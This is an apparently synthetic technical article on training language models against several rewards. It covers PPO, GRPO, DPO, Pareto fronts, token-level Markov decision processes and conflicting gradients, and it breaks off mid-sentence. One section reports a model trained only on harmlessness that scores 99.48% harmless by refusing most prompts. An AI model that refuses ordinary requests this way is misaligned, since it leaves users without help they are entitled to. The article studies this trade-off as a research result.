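# Multi-objective alignment of language models and conflicting reward gradients

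## Training a language model on more than one reward

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model on several rewards at once. Each reward is a number that measures one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness or brevity. A reward conflict occurs when two rewards rank the same answers in opposite order. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a statement that mocks someone's appearance without being too obvious. One model replies with a line asking why the other person is wearing clothes in the 21st century, and another replies that it is not capable of making fun of anyone's appearance. A helpfulness reward would rank the first answer higher because it does what the user asked, while a harmlessness reward would rank the second higher because it is less likely to hurt someone.

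### Reward models and the KL penalty

Rewards for qualities like these usually come from human comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses and marks one as preferred, y_w, and the other as rejected, y_l. A reward model is a network, normally a language model with a new last layer, that learns from many such pairs to give any response a single score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

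P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, labellers should prefer each one half the time. If the scores differ by 2, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

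In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in some conversations, and in others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues instead had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which shows where the two rewards conflict on the same pair. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. The cost model also learned from labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, so a score of zero marks the border between the two.

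*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger dataset built on the same plan, with 44,600 prompts and 166,800 comparisons. Some comparisons have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single overall preference. A model tuned from Llama 2 on the separate labels beat its starting point 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, compared with 84.3% and 88.6% for a model tuned on the single preference. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the difference cannot be attributed to the labels alone. This dataset and Anthropic's are still the usual test beds, for instance in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

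Rewards can come from rules instead of a learned model. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, to train models to solve mathematics problems. Simple rules set each reward to 0 or 1.

Once a reward exists, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy, written π_θ(y|x): the probability of response y to prompt x, given the model's parameters θ. The objective J_i(θ) is the average of reward r_i over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Training seldom maximises J_i alone. It maximises

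J_i(θ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets how much drift a given gain in reward may buy.

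### Three training algorithms

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, samples responses from the current policy and then makes several updates from the same samples. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it needs an advantage A, which is how much better that token scores than the model's average from the same point in the text. A second network, the value model, estimates the average. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. PPO maximises the average of

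min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two bounds by the nearer bound. With ε = 0.2, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a bad one earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by a fifth. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no brake at all. The brake is a soft one. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping removes the incentive to go further but limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence itself. At the first update ρ equals 1 everywhere, and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one.

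The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt, the reward scores them as r_1, …, r_G, and the advantage of response k is

A_k = (r_k − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage and otherwise uses PPO's clipped objective, except for the placement of the KL penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO subtracts it as a separate term. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. It also magnifies rare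 outcomes, a side effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In a group of 64 answers, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of 1 if 32 are right, but about 7.9 if only one is right.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the Z(x) terms cancel, because both responses share a prompt. What remains is a loss on preference pairs that involves only the policy and the reference model:

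L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

Training minimises this loss, which is the same as maximising −L_DPO. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Comparing policies on several objectives

With m rewards, a policy has a vector of scores, J(θ) = (J_1(θ), …, J_m(θ)), so comparing policies requires a definition of "better". One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the score vectors of all Pareto optimal policies make up the Pareto front. In many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other because each scores higher on at least one objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective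 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) concludes that identifying a single best policy requires further information about how the objectives rank.

Four invented policies show how this works. Suppose that they are the only ones available.

| Policy | Helpfulness J_1 | Harmlessness J_2 | Position | Sum with weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | 1 | on the front | 5 |
| Even | 6 | 5 | on the front | 5.5 |
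| Strict | 2 | 8 | on the front | 5 |
| Weak | 4 | 4 | dominated by Even | 4 |

The last column is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, which is the simplest way to supply the missing information. The developer chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and maximises w_1 J_1 + … + w_m J_m. This combines the rewards into one, so any of the algorithms above will run unchanged. Equal weights select Even. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness selects Open, with a weighted sum of 7.4, and the same weight on harmlessness selects Strict, with 6.8. No choice of positive weights selects Weak. Some fronts with other shapes contain Pareto optimal policies that no weights select.

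Researchers often want to grade a whole set of policies, one for each of several weightings, and they usually measure the set's hypervolume. They fix a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective, and measure the region between that point and the policies' scores. With two objectives, this is the area covered by a set of overlapping rectangles, one for each policy. If the reference point is (0, 0), the region extends to Open's helpfulness of 9 for harmlessness between 0 and 1, which gives an area of 9. Between 1 and 5 it extends to Even's 6 and adds 4 × 6 = 24. Between 5 and 8 it extends to Strict's 2 and adds 3 × 2 = 6. The hypervolume is 39. Weak adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside Even's.

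A set of policies that dominates another set always has the larger hypervolume, and according to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), no other common measure has this property. But hypervolume depends on a reference point, which the researcher is free to choose. With the reference point at (0, 0), removing Open would reduce the area by 3 units and removing Strict would reduce it by 6. With the reference point at (0, −10), removing Open would reduce the area by 33 units and removing Strict would still reduce it by 6, which makes Open the more valuable policy even though neither has changed. A difference in hypervolume between two methods is therefore hard to translate into anything a user would notice.

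### Two runs on a single reward each

Li and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on one reward at a time. They started from a chat-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B and ran PPO on it twice. One run used only the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF*. The other used only the cost model from the same work, with its sign reversed so that higher scores meant more harmless responses. They then scored the starting model and both trained models on the 8,210 test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF.

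| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |

Each run raised the score it was trained on a good deal and lowered the other. The loss was larger than the gain in the first run and somewhat smaller in the second. The model trained on harmlessness reached 99.48% by refusing most prompts.

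None of the three models dominates another, so the refusing model doesn't count as a failure under the Pareto definitions. It also beats the starting model when the two scores are weighted equally, with an average of 2.92 against 2.06. Points of helpfulness and harmlessness have no common measure, and the zero of the helpfulness scale is arbitrary, so somebody has to judge how to weight them. GAPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose for training on both rewards together, reached 7.48 on helpfulness and 7.92 on harmlessness. The starting model was therefore well short of the Pareto front and could improve on one objective without getting worse on the other.

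The size of the swings should be treated with caution because the models that scored the answers also supplied the training rewards, and a policy can learn to score well with a particular model without becoming more helpful or more harmless to a person. This doubt applies mainly to the gains, since neither run was trained against the scorer on which its results got worse. The choice of prompts also affects the size of the swings. Ji and colleagues had most of their prompts written to fit categories of harm, and compliance and safety conflict almost as much as they can when a request is for something harmful. The same pattern appeared in a milder form on Anthropic's test prompts, which were not used to train the runs and include a separate set of ordinary requests for help. Training on helpfulness alone lowered the share of harmless answers from 75.17% to 51.25%, and training on harmlessness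 alone lowered the helpfulness score from 5.75 to −2.53.

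## Text generation as a Markov decision process over tokens

A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model writes the response one token at a time, and training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. To connect the score to these token-level changes, researchers treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" if the new state depends only on the current state and action.

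### States, actions and transitions

For a prompt x and a response y = (y_1, …, y_T), Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the process in this way:

- The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, (x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)). The starting state is the prompt alone.
- The action is the next token y_t, which the policy draws with probability π_θ(y_t|s_t).
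- The transition appends that token to the state.
- A special end token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which pays no reward.

In practice a length limit also ends the episode, a condition that *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes into the definition. Appending a token has only one possible result, so all the randomness lies in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

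π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y_1|s_1) · π_θ(y_2|s_2) · … · π_θ(y_T|s_T).

Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward k steps away counts only γ^k as much as an immediate one. This keeps the total reward finite when the future is endless. A response always ends, so Shen and colleagues set γ to 1, the usual choice for language models. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 1% of its full value at the first token. Some PPO implementations keep a discount slightly below 1, but only in the formula that estimates advantages, where it reduces noise.

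### Where the reward enters

Text generation has no built-in reward, unlike a board game, which has a rule for who has won. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the reward as the missing part of the Markov decision process, and developers have to build this reward from data. The simplest arrangement assigns the response's whole score, R(x, y), to the last token and zero to every earlier token.

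PPO's token-by-token KL penalty acts as a charge on each token, so that token t earns

r_t = −β log(π_θ(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)), plus R(x, y) if t = T.

The per-token penalties for a response sum to −β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the average of this sum over the policy's responses is the KL penalty on the whole policy. These penalties give feedback on every token, but only about drift from the reference model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) observes that they carry no information about how to raise the score.

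Chan and colleagues instead spread the score over the tokens. Their reward model is a transformer, which computes an attention weight for each token, and they give each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. Without discounting, the objective depends only on each response's total reward, so dividing the same total differently among the tokens does not change the best policy, although it may change how quickly training finds it.

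### The policy gradient

Written out in full, the objective for one reward is

J(θ) = E_x[Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · R(x, y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Only the probabilities depend on θ. Nobody can add up every possible response, but the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy writes itself:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

This is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Sample some responses, compute for each the direction that makes it more likely, and step along those directions in proportion to the scores. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms,

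∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t).

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. In a general decision process the transitions have probabilities too, but these don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient.

A simpler description of the same task treats the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, so the episode ends after one step. This is called a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and each possible response as an arm. *CPGD* (2025) presents both descriptions. In the one-step view, the gradient is the formula above, R times the gradient of the response's log-probability. In the token view, each token's log-probability gradient is weighted by the reward from that token onwards, since a token can't affect earlier rewards. If the whole reward arrives at the last token and γ is 1, this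 weight is R for every token, and the gradient is R · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t), the same as in the one-step view.

Both versions allow a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average gradient alone. In the one-step view the baseline can vary only with the prompt. In the token view it can vary with every state, and the natural choice is the value V(s), the average reward still to come from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the same average once the policy has chosen token a. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and

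∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t A(s_t, y_t) · ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t)].

### A two-token response

Suppose a user asks whether her poem is good, the poem is poor, and the model writes exactly two tokens. The first is "Quite" or "Not", each with probability 0.5. After "Quite", the model writes "good" with probability 0.8 and "bad" with probability 0.2. After "Not", it writes "good" or "bad" with probability 0.5 each. A reward model scores the response for kindness from 0 to 10.

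| Response | Probability | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Quite good | 0.40 | 10 |
| Quite bad | 0.10 | 0 |
| Not good | 0.25 | 2 |
| Not bad | 0.25 | 6 |

The average score is 6. Suppose the policy has three parameters, u for the probability of "Quite", v for "good" after "Quite", and w for "good" after "Not". Each probability is σ of its parameter, and the slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). For the response "Quite good", the first token contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 along u, and the second contributes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 along v. The gradient of the response's log-probability is therefore (0.5, 0.2, 0), and multiplying it by the response's score of 10 gives (5, 2, 0). The objective gradient is the average of these products over all four responses, weighted by their probabilities, which is (1, 0.8, −0.5). A small step along it makes "Quite" more likely, and makes "good" more likely after "Quite" but less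 likely after "Not".

The same gradient can be computed token by token. Opening with "Quite" leads to an average score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and opening with "Not" leads to 4. The overall average is 6, so their advantages are +2 and −2. After "Quite", the advantage of "good" is 10 − 8 = +2 and that of "bad" is −8. After "Not", they are −2 and +2. Weighting each token's gradient by its advantage, and averaging over how often the policy reaches each state, again gives (1, 0.8, −0.5).

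### Where the two views part

The two views give the same update on average but can give very different updates for a single sample. Suppose the model writes "Quite bad", which scores 0. In the one-step view with a baseline of 6, both tokens get a weight of −6, so the update makes "Quite" less likely even though it is the kinder opening. With the token advantages, "Quite" gets +2 and "bad" gets −8. These still add up to −6, but the update now makes "Quite" more likely and "bad" less likely.

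This requires knowing the values, which PPO estimates with a value model, also called a critic. Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between two ways of using these estimates. Comparing the final reward with the critic's estimate at each token introduces no systematic error but is noisy. Using the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next is less noisy but passes the critic's mistakes on to the policy. PPO normally mixes the two. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) leave out value models because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones in a general and scalable way.

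Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO's single advantage per response turns the token process back into a contextual bandit, and that GRPO then amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right and wrong answers. They trained models in that simpler way on GSM8K (school mathematics) and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle) and got results comparable to GRPO's. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses similar mathematics to prove that scores for whole responses are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even if the true reward falls on individual tokens. The two positions are compatible because an unbiased estimate is right on average but may take many samples to get close to that average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long response earns a single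 score, it remains hard to tell which tokens were responsible.

Even the agreement on average fails in GRPO, because it divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer. Samineni and colleagues argue that this scaling, together with the uniform credit, makes responses grow longer during training, which matters if brevity is one of the objectives.

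When responses are reused after the policy has changed, an exact correction multiplies each response's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, and for long responses it can become so large or so small that a few samples dominate the average. PPO and GRPO therefore correct each token by its own ratio. Han and Hu show that this token-level correction estimates the gradient of a different, "surrogate" objective, and Zheng and colleagues show that it approximates the correct gradient only while the ratios stay close to 1. Even small differences accumulate over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, their product is about 2.72, but the first-order approximation gives 2. The two views give the same gradient when the samples come from the current policy, but this condition holds only roughly because the generation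 and training software can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters.

### DPO as a Q-function

DPO seems to belong entirely to the one-step view, since its derivation treats the response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss from the token process. They start with the KL-penalised objective and allow a reward r(s, a) on any token. The best policy for this objective satisfies, in every state,

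π_opt(a|s) = exp((Q_opt(s, a) − V_opt(s))/β).

Here Q_opt(s, a) is the reward still to come after token a under the best policy, including the KL penalty, and V_opt(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A language model computes its token probabilities in the same way, by giving each possible token a score, called a logit, then exponentiating and normalising the scores. Any language model is therefore the best policy for some token-level reward, with its logits as Q_opt.

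Since appending a token has only one result, Q_opt(s_t, y_t) equals r(s_t, y_t) + β log π_ref(y_t|s_t) + V_opt(s_(t+1)). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

β log(π_opt(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, y_t) + V_opt(s_(t+1)) − V_opt(s_t).

Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate V_opt terms and leaves the total reward minus V_opt(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V_opt(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, as Z(x) did in the original derivation, and the result is the same DPO loss.

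In the token-level MDP, the log-ratio of a single token becomes that token's advantage under the optimal policy, so a DPO model scores every token even though the labellers compared only whole responses. Many different token rewards give each response the same total, and comparisons of whole responses can't distinguish between them, but they all produce the same advantages. DPO can therefore learn at which token a response's prospects changed, but not which token a labeller liked or disliked.

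How well it learns this in practice is less certain. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues introduced two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. Their 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model identified the altered tokens and scored the rest much as before. They present this as a qualitative result that needs a larger study.

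Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) provide a firmer test in *DPO Meets PPO*. They trained a DPO model, used its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO, and varied only where in the response they gave those rewards. They used Llama-3-8B as the base model and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The win rate was 27.0% with rewards at every token, 23.8% when the same rewards were delayed to the end of each sentence, and 21.1% when they were delayed to the end of the response. In a further run, they subtracted the DPO total at the last token, so that each response's total reward equaled its ordinary reward-model score and the log-ratios only changed how that total was distributed across tokens. This run reached 27.5%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO, although the reward models in those two runs differed in size. In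 theory, the placement of a fixed total does not affect the best policy, but it evidently mattered a good deal in training runs of limited length.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the search for the best response. In their example with two possible tokens and three positions, the number of responses to try falls from 8 to at most 4. But the proof assumes that the learner has access to the true reward of each token, which human comparisons don't provide.

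### Several rewards at once

To bring in m objectives, one replaces the single reward by a list, r(s, a) = (r_1(s, a), …, r_m(s, a)). The states, actions and transitions stay as they are. Each objective has its own value function V_i, its own advantage A_i and its own gradient:

g_i = E[Σ_t A_i(s_t, y_t) · ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t)].

The factor ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t) is the same for every objective. The objective gradients differ only because the advantages give the same tokens different weights.

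Suppose a second reward model scores the replies about the poem for candour, giving 0 to "Quite good", 10 to both "Quite bad" and "Not good", and 6 to "Not bad". The average is 5, and the advantages are as follows.

| State | Token | Kindness advantage | Candour advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quite | +2 | −3 |
| Prompt | Not | −2 | +3 |
| After "Quite" | good | +2 | −2 |
| After "Quite" | bad | −8 | +8 |
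| After "Not" | good | −2 | +2 |
| After "Not" | bad | +2 | −2 |

Every token that helps one objective hurts the other. The candour gradient is (−1.5, −0.8, 0.5), and its inner product with the kindness gradient is −2.39, so the gradients also conflict.

With one reward, the best token in a state is the one with the highest Q_opt, but with two rewards there may be no token that is best for both. "Quite" can lead to a kindness score of 10, while "Not" can lead to a candour score of 10 and still keep some kindness. "Not" also has no single best value, because its best continuation depends on the objective. "Not bad" scores 6 on both, while "Not good" scores 2 for kindness and 10 for candour. In a weighted sum, the weights therefore determine even the first token. A weight on kindness above 0.6 selects "Quite good", a weight between 0.5 and 0.6 selects "Not bad", and a lower weight selects "Not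 good".

For a given policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values, so a developer who has fixed the weights can combine the rewards and train one critic. A method that needs separate gradients for each objective needs a critic for each, or one critic with m outputs. GRPO needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each reward in each group of responses. A DPO model encodes the Q-function of one reward, so token scores for kindness and for candour would require two DPO models. In practice, much of this token-level computation is not used. Zhong and colleagues mention two earlier methods that train on several rewards and note that both assign scores at the sentence level. Other work gives each objective credit for its own part of a response.

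### How far the assumptions hold

The Markov property holds automatically here because the state contains the entire history. Chan and colleagues point out that the last token alone would not be enough, since in the poem example "bad" is the harsh choice after "Quite" and the gentle one after "Not". The best choice may also depend on how much room is left before the length limit, but *ShiQ* (2025) notes that the state already includes this information. However, a state hardly ever occurs twice, so a critic can't average over repeated visits and has to generalise from other texts, which helps to explain why good critics are hard to train.

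Transitions are deterministic only while the model writes alone. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent whose outputs alternate with replies from its environment, and which earns a reward only at the last token it writes in the interaction. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the environment moves to one of two states with equal probability, whatever the agent does first, and the second action that earns a reward of 1 is different in each state. An agent that observes the state before choosing its second action always earns 1, while one that fixes both actions in advance earns 0.5 on average. The one-step view, in which the whole response is chosen from the prompt alone, therefore no longer covers every useful policy.

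The policy gradient still holds after this change, provided that the sum includes only tokens the model wrote, because the environment's replies don't depend on θ. The token-level interpretation of DPO no longer fully holds. In its derivation, the values cancel because the next state is certain. If a search engine might return either a useful page or a useless one, the value of the state the agent reaches can differ from the value it could expect. The log-ratios then no longer add up to the total reward, and DPO can't distinguish a response that did well by luck from one that did well by skill.

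The reward may also depend on facts missing from the text, such as what the user wants. For example, the same question about a poem may come from a nervous child or from a writer about to pay for a print run. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, define text generation as a partially observable process, in which the model sees the history of tokens but not the underlying state, which can include facts about the user. A policy that sees only the tokens can at best maximise the average reward over everyone who might have sent them. It could ask the user a question, but if the episode ends with the model's response, the only reward is the reward model's score for asking. Lambert and Calandra then treat the task as a contextual bandit, because the discount is 1 and the model takes no further action on the prompt.

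The token-level versions of DPO assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score of each response replaced by the sum of its token rewards. Neither Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues test whether people choose this way. The formula requires preferences to be consistent. If labellers prefer response a to b 88% of the time, and b to c 88% of the time, they must prefer a to c about 98% of the time. Labellers who care about several qualities can violate this. Suppose three responses rank a, b, c on kindness, b, c, a on candour and c, a, b on brevity. A labeller who picks whichever response wins on more qualities will prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No single reward can reproduce that cycle, but separate rewards for each quality can. Zhong and colleagues mention methods that drop the formula and let two language models compete under a general model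 of preferences. Real comparisons are also noisy. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models often match at most 60–75% of the labels they were not trained on.

Finally, J_i is an average, so good responses can offset terrible ones. If 99 responses score +1 for harmlessness and one scores −50, the average is still 0.49. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of *Safe RLHF*, which limits average harm. They kept the token process but changed the objective to the average over the worst-scoring share of responses, phasing the change in so that the model also learned from its successes. On tasks such as continuing a hostile comment without toxicity, their models scored higher than ones trained on the ordinary average, especially on the most hostile prompts.

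## What a gradient conflict is and where it comes from

The objective gradients show how a small update for one objective affects another. If training moves the parameters from θ to θ + ηg_1, where η is a small step size, the second objective changes by

J_2(θ + ηg_1) − J_2(θ) ≈ η⟨g_1, g_2⟩.

The inner product ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step along either one lowers the other objective. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity,

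cos(g_1, g_2) = ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ / (‖g_1‖ · ‖g_2‖),

which has the same sign but always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying a reward by ten makes its gradient ten times longer and leaves the cosine alone. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, used this definition for networks that learn several tasks at once, and work on language models has adopted it.

### A policy with three responses

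Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt and has one parameter for each, its logit. It turns the logits into probabilities as a language model does for tokens, a calculation called the softmax. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the gradient for this case. Its entry for each response is the response's probability times its advantage. Let the three responses be equally likely, with these rewards:

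| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| First advantage | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second advantage | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Each gradient is its row of advantages divided by 3. The inner product is (−0.2 + 0 + 0.1)/9 ≈ −0.011 and the cosine is about −0.19, so the gradients conflict. A step along g_1 moves probability from response 3 to response 1, which lowers the expected second reward by 0.2 per unit of probability moved.

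But raising the logit of response 2 and lowering that of response 3 by the same amount helps both objectives. This step has an inner product of 0.17 with g_1 and 0.27 with g_2, so it is a common ascent direction. The sum g_1 + g_2 is one too.

Two nonzero gradients have a common ascent direction unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If both are scaled to length 1 and added, the sum has an inner product of 1 + cos(g_1, g_2) with each scaled gradient, which is positive for any cosine above −1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that opposing gradients may leave no update that improves every objective. With three objectives, this can happen even when no two gradients are exactly opposed. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120° to one another have pairwise cosines of −0.5 but add up to zero, so no step can have a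 positive inner product with all of them.

The replies to the poem show that a step can improve both objectives even when their gradients conflict severely. The kindness and candour gradients, (1, 0.8, −0.5) and (−1.5, −0.8, 0.5), have a cosine of −0.98. Suppose a step changes the parameter for "Quite" by −1 and the parameter for "good" after "Not" by −2.5. Per unit of step size, the first change lowers kindness by 1 point and raises candour by 1.5, while the second raises kindness by 1.25 and lowers candour by 1.25. Both objectives rise by 0.25 because the policy produces "Not bad" more often.

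### Reward conflicts, trade-offs and unequal sizes

A reward conflict depends only on the rewards, whereas a gradient conflict also depends on the policy. In the three-response example, the rewards always rank responses 1 and 2 in opposite order, but the cosine changes with the probabilities:

| Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | J_1 | J_2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.26 | +0.44 |
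| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.19 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | −0.83 |

When the policy mostly gives response 3, which scores badly on both rewards, both gradients point away from it. As response 3 becomes rarer, the gradients depend more on the choice between responses 1 and 2. The gradients can therefore agree early in training and conflict later, even if the rewards don't change.

The Pareto front in this example consists of the policies that never give response 3. Between the two ends of the front, a policy can change only by moving probability between responses 1 and 2, which raises one objective and lowers the other. The gradients there are exactly opposite, and the developer has to choose which objective to favor. The policy with equal probabilities also has conflicting gradients, but it is well short of the front. It scores 0.5 and 0.4, while a policy that gives response 1 a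 fifth of the time and response 2 otherwise would score 0.6 and 0.8. A negative cosine between the gradients therefore doesn't show that improving one objective requires worsening the other.

One gradient can also dominate the update without conflicting with the other. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*ORPG*, 2026) point out that even when two gradients agree in direction, their lengths determine how much each contributes to the sum. If g_1 and g_2 are at right angles and g_1 is ten times as long, a step along their sum raises J_1 a hundred times as much as J_2.

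Conflicting gradients do the most damage when their lengths are also very unequal. A step along g_1 + g_2 lowers J_2 only if ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ is below −‖g_2‖². With a cosine of −0.19, g_1 would have to be more than 5.3 times as long as g_2. Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since the average gradient is still the right direction for raising the average objective. They expect harm when a conflict coincides with very unequal lengths and high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. The objective with the larger gradient then gains less than that gradient predicts, and the other objective loses more than predicted.

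### How advantages produce a conflict

The sign of the inner product comes from the policy gradient, in which each objective scales the same vector, ψ = ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t), by its own advantage. Statisticians call ψ the score vector, though it has nothing to do with a reward model's score. For one sampled token, the inner product of two objectives' contributions is

⟨A_1 ψ, A_2 ψ⟩ = A_1 A_2 ‖ψ‖².

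Since ‖ψ‖² can't be negative, the sign depends only on the advantages. The two contributions point in exactly opposite directions if the token is above average under one reward and below average under the other, and in the same direction if it is on the same side of average under both.

A real update averages over many tokens. Take a batch of B responses and number all their tokens together. Each gradient estimate is (1/B) Σ_a A_i(a) ψ_a, so

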